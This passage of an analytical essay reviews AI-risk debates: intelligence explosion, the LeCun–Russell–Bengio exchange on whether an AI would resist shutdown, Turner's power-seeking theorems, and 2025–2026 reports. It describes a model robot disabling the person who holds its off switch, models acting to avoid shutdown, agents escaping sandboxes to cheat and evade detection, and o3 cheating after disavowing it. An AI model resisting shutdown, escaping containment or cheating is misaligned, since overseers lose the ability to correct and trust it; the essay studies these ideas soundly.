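The forum essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* also makes a better version of Chollet's observation about IQ. It points out that physicists don't run the world, and that the most powerful people aren't the most talented at abstract thought. An AI that became brilliant at science might therefore not be equally good at gaining power. The essay accepts that somebody could build an AI with political skills too.

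### AlphaGo Zero's three days

Chollet's central claim was that individuals can't do what civilizations do. Yudkowsky answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had announced only weeks before. Unlike the original AlphaGo, which started from records of human games, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and was far better than any human within three days. No person could have reinvented the game alone and then beaten the masters, so a single system had surpassed everything human civilization had learned about Go. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

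Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong young players. He concluded that human brains don't combine very efficiently, so an AI might not need the brainpower of a thousand people to outdo a thousand people.

Together the two games refute any general rule that one mind can't beat a civilization. They are much weaker evidence about AI research, because Go is unusually easy to practice. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with a clear winner. A researcher with an idea for a better AI may have to train a large model to test it, and may still be unsure afterwards whether it works. AlphaGo Zero also got better at Go without getting better at designing Go programs, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it was nothing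 like a seed AI. He asked why anyone should suppose that Go differs sharply from the problems humans solve, but the computation an AI experiment can require is a reason to suppose so.

Developers built the general systems that followed more like the original AlphaGo, starting with an enormous record of human work and adding reinforcement learning later. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and seven years later AI was superhuman at some kinds of research and unreliable at others.

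MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) still cites AlphaGo Zero's three days of training as one reason to think that AI with human-level generality would "quickly" lead to superintelligence. It also notes that Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. This is a fair warning that the range of human ability may be narrow compared with what is possible. It would be better evidence about speed if AI had passed through the human range as quickly in work that it can't practice by playing against itself.

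### A small model of self-improvement

Neither man gave a calculation, although Yudkowsky's earlier *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had identified the quantity that matters. This is how much further improvement an AI gets by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he called returns on cognitive reinvestment.

A simple model shows why this matters so much. Suppose each generation of AI is better than the last by the same amount, and the first takes 12 months to develop. Each new generation then helps its developers, so research goes faster by some factor. But the easy discoveries come first, so each generation also needs more work than the one before:

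months for the next generation = months for this one × (growth in work ÷ growth in speed)

If speed doubles with each generation and the work grows by half, the second generation takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and so on. If the work doubles too, every generation takes 12 months. If speed grows by only half while the work doubles, each generation takes a third longer than the last.

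The last column of the table adds a bottleneck to the accelerating case. AI can speed up the 9 of the first 12 months spent thinking and programming, but not the 3 months spent waiting for computers to finish experiments. Both kinds of work still grow by half each time.

| Generation | Speed ×2, work ×1.5 | Speed ×2, work ×2 | Speed ×1.5, work ×2 | Speed ×2, work ×1.5, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
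| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.0 | 12 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 12 | 21.3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 12 | 28.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 12 | 37.9 | 18.0 |

In the first case, the time per generation shrinks so fast that the total never exceeds 48 months, however many generations there are. No real process can keep this up forever, but one that came close for even ten generations would count as an explosion. In the steady case, AI doubles the speed of research every year, but an outsider would still see only one new generation a year. So AI can help a great deal with its own development without causing an explosion.

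The bottleneck illustrates Chollet's argument numerically. Development speeds up slightly at first, but by the fifth generation the developers spend about 15 of their 18 months waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky would reply that clever developers, human or artificial, would buy more computers or find experiments that need fewer of them. If they could also double the speed of the experiments, the last column would match the first.

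In the model, a modest change in two numbers makes the difference between an explosion and a stall, and nobody knew those numbers in 2017. The model therefore doesn't support either man's position, and both "recursive improvement explodes" and "recursive improvement is linear" are too general.

### Evidence from 2026

Researchers can now estimate part of the speed factor. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup.

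This is strong evidence against Chollet's view that better AI would make no real difference to a process civilization was already running, but it has limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. Well-specified tasks are also the kind AI learns most easily.

We can't tell from a single doubling which column of the table we are in, because progress in the last column also speeds up at first and then slows down. To tell the difference, researchers would have to see whether the next generation of models brings another increase of similar size without a matching increase in spending.

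Also in November, OpenAI published figures on individual tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

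A company wouldn't spend that much to speed up something that wasn't a bottleneck, so Yudkowsky was right that the speed of human thought had been holding research back. But the gap between 79 and 25 percent is the sort of problem Chollet had in mind. If agents do one part of a job well and another part badly, people have to do the second part, and it soon takes up most of the time. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise since March may come from their learning what agents are good at.

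No AI has yet designed its own successor unaided, though OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chollet's flat "No" is therefore untested, but he stated it with far more confidence than his argument could support. His description of the near future has held up much better. He expected AIs to contribute to civilization, which would use them to make better AIs, and AI companies work more or less this way today.

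Chollet's argument has held up less well in mathematics. He wrote in 2017 that the field was "not advancing significantly faster today than it did in 1920". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis on LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematicians' papers had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

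Generations of mathematicians working together had failed to solve many of these problems, so a machine can go further than a civilization in a subject more important than Go. But the machines had learned their mathematics from that civilization. When a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that a central theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined, it complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof depended on.

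Mathematics is also a subject where bottlenecks matter little. A mathematician doesn't need to wait for a crop to grow or a model to train, and a computer can check a finished proof. The sudden acceleration in mathematics is good evidence of what AI can do when thinking is nearly all of the work, but it doesn't show that medicine or AI research will speed up as much.

### What the one-program picture missed

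In 2002, Yudkowsky described a seed AI that would improve itself by rewriting its own code. By 2017 he had partly moved away from this idea, and wrote that he would now talk more generally about how a system's power grows with resources and further work, with self-improvement as only one contribution. He also thought it mattered little whether the system was one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaved as if it had coherent goals.

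Making a much better AI model today usually means training again on a huge number of chips, which takes time and a great deal of money. The older picture of AI as mainly code that a clever programmer could tidy up still misleads people about how it would improve. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An AI that wanted to improve itself in secret would need to hide very large spending on electricity, unless it found a far cheaper method.

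No project has left all the others behind, either. In December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The true gap is larger, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. If research is speeding up, three months will also come to mean a bigger difference in ability. But several companies in at least two countries are still close enough to compete, so the problem is as much about rivalry and law as about getting a single program right.

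Finally, the improvement has been visible for years, and no obscure program has suddenly gone from incompetence to mastery. People have used a series of increasingly capable models, researchers have measured how long a task each can finish, and governments have had time to respond, whether or not they have used it well. None of this rules out an explosion later. In the first column of the table, the early generations also take most of a year each, and an observer in the second year would see nothing strange.

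### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander returned to Chollet's starting question of whether intelligence can keep growing. Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate on September 20. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and reward clever put-downs. He praised Alexander but repeated that most stories of AI doom were "preposterous". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied in October with both argument and insult, and Pinker published a much longer answer in November.

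Pinker complained that the pessimists treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He thought an intelligent system was a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can't know more about the world than it learns from observation and experiment.

Chollet's best point is that reasoning can't always replace experiment. However well a machine reasons, it can't deduce which of two drugs will cure a disease if the available data fit both. Someone has to try the drugs and wait to see whether patients recover, and better reasoning doesn't shorten that wait. AI research has the same bottleneck whenever the only way to test an idea is to train a model. This is a reason to expect some kinds of progress to be slow, but not to expect AI to stop near the human level, since people face the same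 limit and a better reasoner needs fewer experiments to learn the same thing.

Alexander answered that he didn't need a deep theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepted that progress must level off eventually but saw no good argument that it would level off at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

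He also had evidence that "more intelligent" is a meaningful description. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and across species of primates. According to Alexander, it also appears across generations of AI, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without training specifically for these skills.

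This is enough for his purpose, because a method of development that improves nearly every skill at once could produce a machine that is better than people at nearly everything, even if no single quantity inside the machine has grown. Pinker could still object that the pattern partly results from how companies work. Each generation of models gets more computing power and more data on almost every subject, so their skills should rise together. The skills also don't rise evenly, as OpenAI's figures for research tasks show.

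Alexander was largely right about Pinker's record, though he simplified it a little. He wrote that Pinker had guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep making GPT-3's silly mistakes. Pinker's actual answer was more guarded. Asked whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, he wrote in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples*, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He doubted it because he agreed with critics that the models lacked an understanding of the world, and he added that even success would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. His doubt was mistaken. GPT-4 could count trophies on a table, which earlier models could not, and by October 2026, as Alexander pointed out, AI was solving famous problems in mathematics.

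Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacked past predictions, starting with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Pinker wrote that Alexander and his co-authors had considered 2027 the most likely year at the time, and that 2027 was now about six weeks away. He conceded that their median estimates were somewhat later.

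Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, reduced the quarrel to the question "Smarter at what?" The question is fair to put to Alexander, but by late 2026 the list of possible answers had become very long. Yudkowsky had addressed this kind of question in 2017. He wrote that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who would rather not call this a gap in intelligence could "call it what you like".

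## LeCun and Zador: would an AI resist being switched off?

Safety writers thought a brilliant machine would not let people switch it off. They argued from instrumental convergence that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stay on. In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador called this fear a misunderstanding, and Stuart Russell answered them in public.

### The article and the argument under it

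In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 26, 2019), LeCun and Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", and that we associate the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. Female orangutans are intelligent but don't seek dominance, while competing males sometimes fight over them, so LeCun and Zador suspected that testosterone matters more to this drive than intelligence does. They concluded that because AI never went through natural selection, it never needed a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

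This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a clever machine to be ambitious. It is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which also separates intelligence from goals. But evolution may be only one of several ways to produce something that protects itself, and the article gave no reason to rule out the others.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where a reader named Elliot Olds suggested another way an AI might come to resist being shut down. Olds argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist because it can't trade when it is off. Russell joined in, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to respond. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange.

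### The robot and the coffee

Russell described a small *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. His agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and it has a button that disables the person. Russell said that the agent "will necessarily press that button", although nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

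Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the person has a 0.01 chance of switching the robot off before it delivers, and disabling the person is free:

leave the person alone: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

disable the person: 1 × 1 = 1

A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore disable the person. Now suppose its designers subtract a penalty for doing so. If the penalty is 0.005, disabling the person is worth 0.995 and the robot still does it. If the penalty is anything above 0.01, the robot leaves the person alone. In general, it disables the person only if

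cost of disabling < chance of being switched off × value lost

The right-hand side can vary a great deal, as the table shows.

| Situation | Chance that the person uses the switch | Cups at stake | Penalty that protects the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup on an ordinary day | 0.01 | 1 | more than 0.01 |
| One cup, but the robot is about to scald somebody | 0.9 | 1 | more than 0.9 |
| A cup a day for ten years | 0.01 | 3,650 | more than 36.5 |

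A penalty of 0.02 works on the ordinary day but fails when the robot is about to scald somebody, which is when people most need the switch. A penalty of 1,000 works in all three cases, but only against actions that count as disabling a person, so the robot might still lock the room where the switch is.

Russell was right about the model as he defined it, for which the result is proved. Whether a real machine would behave the same way depends on what its objective includes and what it has learned in training.

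Russell had been less careful in an earlier interview with *Vanity Fair*. LeCun kept saying there was no reason for machines to have any self-preservation instinct, and Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". He was right that a machine can have a reason to preserve itself even if nobody programs one in. But he also said this was true of "any goal whatsoever", and that a robot fetching coffee would kill a person who threatened it on the way, because it has to counter any risk to the coffee. A robot whose goal is to use no electricity has no such reason, and neither does one that expects a better robot to take over and bring the coffee more reliably. Countering every risk also makes sense only if the robot loses nothing it values by doing so. Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of stopping the coffee, and removing the threat would make the coffee late. A robot that values late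 coffee less than 99% as much as coffee on time would do better to ignore the threat.

### LeCun's five counterarguments

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a "fantasy world" whose engineers were brilliant enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them terrible goals. He gave five reasons:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
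2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
3. Competent designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine behaved badly in a way they had not foreseen.
4. Physics limits every machine, and even a superintelligent one would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a person is vulnerable to a virus.
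5. A second machine designed only to neutralize the first would win "every time" if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

These ideas were reasonable. Safety researchers were already studying limited tasks, ways to correct a machine's goals, physical confinement and the use of one AI to check another, but they had mostly found these harder to make work than LeCun suggested.

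He was right that a robot with one cup to deliver has no reason to stay on afterwards. But before the delivery, it still has a reason to disable the person who might switch it off, and a robot with a permanent job never finishes.

LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that an objective would need too many exceptions for people to list, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before it was safe enough. A car's designers also know what brakes have to do, whereas the coffee robot's designers would have to foresee that it might lock a room as well as that it might disable a person.

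The proposal to add new terms later has a more serious gap. Suppose the robot's owners want to change its goal from coffee to tea. A robot whose only goal is coffee will count the change as lost coffee, so the inequality that applied to the off switch applies here too. LeCun's mechanism works if the robot does not interfere with it, but whether the robot would interfere was the point in dispute.

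A physical attack would work well against a robot in a kitchen, but it would be harder to use against a program running in several data centers, or one that a hospital couldn't do without.

LeCun overstated his claim that a specialized defender would win every time. He gave no evidence for "every time", and the defender would have to recognize which machines were dangerous without becoming dangerous itself. He compared the defender to a police force with authority only over AI. The defender would need its own well-chosen objective, so somebody would still have to solve the original problem for at least one powerful machine.

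### Zador on the risk to the robot

Zador questioned whether disabling the person was the best plan. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is risky because others will retaliate, perhaps with robots built to protect humans.

His objection fits into the coffee example. If attacking the person gives the robot a 5 percent chance of being destroyed before it delivers the coffee, the attack is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better to accept the risk of being switched off. This is a weakness in Russell's story as a prediction, because he assumed the attack carried no risk. But if a more capable robot can cut that risk to half a percent, the attack is worth 0.995 and is again the better plan. The threat of retaliation therefore gives people the least protection against the most capable machines.

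Zador also argued that an omnipotent robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's scenario to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct answer that hardly anyone would choose. Killing is probably an unusual solution, but the force field would still stop anyone from switching the robot off, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid. In arguing that the robot wouldn't be violent, Zador accepted that it might resist shutdown.

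### What Bengio thought they disagreed about

Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered, citing social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped only after finding that the objective was wrong.

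The example supports both men. It shows that capable engineers, not only stupid ones, can put a bad objective into a system that reaches billions of people. It also shows that they can replace the objective afterwards, as LeCun said, but Facebook's software could not have resisted the change.

LeCun expected mistakes and thought people would learn from them, as they had when early jetliners lost their wings. Bengio agreed that this had worked in the past but worried that it would work less well as machines and organizations became more powerful. A smarter agent can more easily exploit a flaw in its objective, and each mistake does more damage and leaves people less time to react. Engineers could learn from jetliner crashes because each crash harmed only a small number of people.

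LeCun also claimed, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it. People can dispute whether climate change threatens human existence, but LeCun had no argument for such a general rule.

Bengio had summed up the debate earlier in the thread, just after Russell's answer to Rossi. He thought it came down to whether people could deal with machines whose values differ from ours. He wasn't sure they could, but he found it reasonable to think they would learn to. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and Russell was not. Neither side had given such a number, but the two sides could agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million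 expected deaths.

He also worried that even if researchers found a safe design, one greedy or foolish person could release an unsafe one. The others had hardly discussed this risk.

Bengio also liked Russell's remedy of making the machine uncertain about its objective. Suppose a robot assigns a 60 percent chance that making coffee now is worth 1 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −1, perhaps because the noise would wake a baby. If the robot makes the coffee regardless, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it lets a well-informed person decide whether to switch it off, the person will do so in the bad case, making that case worth 0 and raising the expected value to 0.6. The off switch is therefore useful to the robot, because the person has information about the coffee's value that the robot lacks.

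If people decide wrongly with probability *e*, leaving the decision to them is worth 0.6 − *e*, which is still better than 0.2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. But a robot that is certain the coffee is worth 1 gains nothing from asking and loses whenever people make a mistake. Russell's remedy therefore needs a machine that stays uncertain for the right reasons, and he had not shown how to build one that was also very capable.

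### Objectives that people can train

LeCun's most practical suggestion was to give autonomous AI systems "a trainable part in their objective". Their handlers could then teach them to behave properly through simple interaction, much as people bring up children, without rewriting their code.

This resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers now use on most leading chatbots. LeCun was right that ordinary interaction can shape a machine's behavior without anyone writing a full list of rules. Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues had already trained a simulated robot with human feedback in 2017, so the idea did not originate with him.

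The two approaches also differ in when the machine uses what people have taught it. LeCun envisioned a machine that would use its objective while choosing what to do. A chatbot normally answers users without using the reward model that helped to train it. The success of today's chatbots is therefore good evidence that training by handlers works, but not that LeCun's machine would.

LeCun proposed that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other powerful systems, like the *discriminator* in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one part produces images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed, the other part learns to produce the same few things that fool it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, where answers eventually got worse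 as their scores on a learned reward model kept rising.

### Turner's theorems

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, was working on a theory of instrumental convergence when the debate took place, and he wished he had finished in time to send it to the participants. He and four co-authors, including Rohin Shah, presented the theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which a leading machine learning conference accepted in 2021. They asked what the best behavior would be under most reward functions, whereas Russell had considered only one.

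Suppose a robot can end up in any of four conditions and remain there forever: switched off, or switched on in the kitchen, the library or the garden. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these conditions, and "off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them. A robot that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will therefore prefer to stay on in the other 18. If it could be on in 99 places instead of three, it would prefer to stay on in 99 percent of the possible assignments.

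Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one choice leaves open a copy of everything that another choice leaves open, plus more, the first is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. They applied the result to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which a ghost can end the game. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, favor staying alive because a living player can reach many more situations.

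They also gave a definition of power. The power of a state is how well an agent starting there can do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values future rewards compared with immediate ones. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent had no control over it. The first fraction keeps the result on the same scale whatever γ is.

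If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off has a power of 1/2, because it gets one reward and can't change it. An agent that can choose freely among *n* lasting conditions has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two conditions and 9/10 for nine.

The theorems rebut the charge that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine them as human. They show that the tendency to seek power depends on which states an agent can reach, not on testosterone or evolution. They also show that Russell's "any goal whatsoever" is too strong, because some reward functions favor being switched off.

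But "most reward functions" means most of the possible ones, not most of the ones people would choose. Nearly all possible strings of letters are nonsense, but most of the strings in a newspaper make sense because somebody picked them. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that their proofs covered only agents that behave optimally in finite models. They still wrote that agents of the kind they studied "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". A later version of the paper added a caution that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

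### Turner's second thoughts

In 2021 Turner reviewed the Facebook debate and called it "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and he thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he thought they should all have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power will be the best course for an AI, or that training will teach it to seek power, given the world we live in and the objectives it is likely to have.

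This criticism was fair. Russell had shown that an agent can have a reason to disable a person, and LeCun had replied that competent designers would not build such an agent, but neither had estimated how often designers would fail.

Turner soon doubted his own approach. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties we want in a powerful AI. The next year he argued that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming its goal. He later wrote that the power-seeking paper had assumed the opposite "super strongly", and that he had misdirected thousands of hours of his own work. The theorems are still true, but they describe the best behavior for a given reward function, and a trained network may be far from optimal or may pursue a different goal.

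LeCun had made a similar point in 2019, when he told Russell that developers train systems in advance to optimize an objective, and that the systems then carry out their tasks "with no regards to the objective". He used this to argue that no existing AI could come up with dangerous strategies on its own. His description fit image classifiers well, but it is much less reassuring about an agent that plans for hours to finish a task, because such an agent can pursue the task even if it never thinks about reward.

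A 2022 sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. It showed that a similar tendency appears in many kinds of decision-making if people can redirect the process toward different goals. This makes the mathematics more relevant to trained systems, but it still counts possible goals and does not predict which ones training will produce.

### How much power would an AI seek?

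In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals. But he thinks safety writers have concluded too quickly from this that an agent with one of those goals will seek power, and especially that it will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

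The coffee robot has only one goal, so it has nothing to weigh against the coffee. If it also cared about the person, it would harm them only if the harm mattered less to it than the coffee. Thorstad points out that "misaligned" covers both kinds of robot. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no danger to humanity. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that an AI would care far too little about human control of the future, or far too much about something else.

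This is a strong objection to treating instrumental convergence as a complete argument. Thorstad is less convincing when he uses a chatbot's answers to suggest that modern AI would avoid the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Such answers aren't enough to show how a model would act, because in METR's experiments, o3 rejected cheating when asked about it and then cheated anyway.

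Tests in 2025 and 2026 now provide some direct evidence, because some AI models acted to avoid being shut down. People mainly dispute whether this shows a general tendency toward self-preservation, as Geoffrey Hinton argued in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), or only that the models followed instructions to put a goal above everything else.

The second explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because Russell's robot also only pursues the goal it was given. But it supports LeCun's view that much depends on the objective people give the machine. Neither explanation requires the machine to have evolved.

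### Should AI have goals at all?

Bengio, who acted as a mediator in 2019, now makes Russell's argument himself. He said in a World Economic Forum podcast that "in order to achieve almost any mission you need to preserve yourself". He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate what is true and answer questions, and he told the World Economic Forum (2026) that it would have no aims beyond "being truthful in the answers they give to our questions". In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

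LeCun disagreed in a post the following month, after Bengio had spoken at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces what LeCun wrote. He doubted that any system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but thought this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". Contrary to Bengio, he recommended that designers give AI explicit goals and build it so that it can do nothing except fulfill them within its safety guardrails.

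His remark about emulation creates a problem for the 2019 article. LeCun and Zador had argued that AI would lack a survival instinct because it didn't evolve. But people did evolve, and they have written a great deal about wanting to stay alive, so a model that imitates human writing could pick up something like that wish. The model would not need to have evolved, or to have worked out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Neither side discussed this possibility in 2019.

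LeCun and Bengio disagree partly because they use the word "objective" differently. Developers would train Scientist AI to be accurate, and accuracy is an objective in LeCun's sense. Bengio wants to avoid a narrower kind of objective, where an AI tries to bring about particular outcomes in the world. Weather models are trained to be accurate and are very useful, though they don't try to bring about any outcome.

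Bengio's proposal is close to the tool that Karnofsky described in 2012, and it faces some of the same objections, including the commercial pressure to build agents anyway. Bengio's partial answer to that pressure is that an honest predictor could be used to police other developers' harmful AI. This is a more modest version of LeCun's defensive machine from 2019, since the predictor would only have to judge whether an action was dangerous, not defeat another AI.

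LeCun's guardrails improve on a simple penalty. A robot penalized for disabling the person will still do it if the reward is large enough, whereas a guardrail rules out the action whatever the reward. But the designers still have to specify which actions to rule out, and a machine that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will tend to find the ones they missed. LeCun said the machine would have to obey "by construction", but nobody has yet built a highly capable general system with that guarantee.

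LeCun's argument doesn't depend on human-level AI being far off. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report on a 2025 session, he thought AI could reach human level within five to ten years, though probably not through language models. He expects progress to be gradual. At a press conference in Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft (Park 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, in Korean). This is more reassuring than his February post, in which he called the same models intrinsically unsafe.

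The two men also interpreted the year's incidents differently. In September, Bengio described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. His article, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, connected these incidents to the wider history of AI behaving in ways nobody intended. Constantin (2026), in *I think he’s completely deluded*, reported that LeCun blamed leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. Forlini (2026) gave LeCun's overall view in the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

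LeCun had identified a real flaw, since a better sandbox would have prevented some of the harm. That flaw let the agent out, but the agent left because leaving helped it complete its task. If a developer fixes the flaw, the agent will still use the next one it finds.

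## Russell and others: explaining skepticism by tribalism and self-interest

Within weeks of his exchange with LeCun, Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* (2019), which includes a chapter called "The Not-So-Great AI Debate". In that chapter, he answered the skeptics' arguments and suggested why intelligent people made arguments he thought so poor.

Safety writers gave four main explanations for their critics' views: confusion, loyalty to their field, careers or incomes that depended on AI, and an inability to face the conclusion. Muehlhauser's 2015 tags "malevolence confusion" and "consciousness confusion" are examples of the first. Unlike the other three explanations, which are about the person, a charge of confusion points to a mistake that a reader can look for in the argument.

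Motives do matter when someone asks to be trusted as an expert. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a researcher tells you it is safe. If researchers would say this 90 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, you should now be about 82 percent confident that AI is safe. If career pressure raised the 20 percent to 80 percent, you should be only about 53 percent confident. The assurance would then be very weak evidence of safety, but it still wouldn't be evidence of danger. And if the researcher gives an argument, you can check it without knowing the researcher's motives.

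### What Russell meant by "denial"

In a magazine article based on the chapter, Russell complained that "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial". He mostly used "denial" for any argument that there was no real problem, although the word sounds like a psychological diagnosis. He used "deflection" for arguments that accepted the problem but gave reasons to do nothing about it.

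Russell described some of what he called denial as "more sophisticated". Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Russell called Kelly "remarkably perceptive" and did not speculate about his motives.

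Russell came closer to explaining the skepticism in the book's first chapter, where he wrote that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers. He compared them to a bus driver who steers toward a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first.

### The sentence about superhuman robots

Russell's main example of researchers denying that their own field could succeed was a sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), which said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The report came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that commissions a report from a panel of experts every five years. The first panel, which wrote this report, had 17 members, including Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni.

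Russell took the report's statement to mean that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never said so in public before. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument for the claim in the report, and he asked what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

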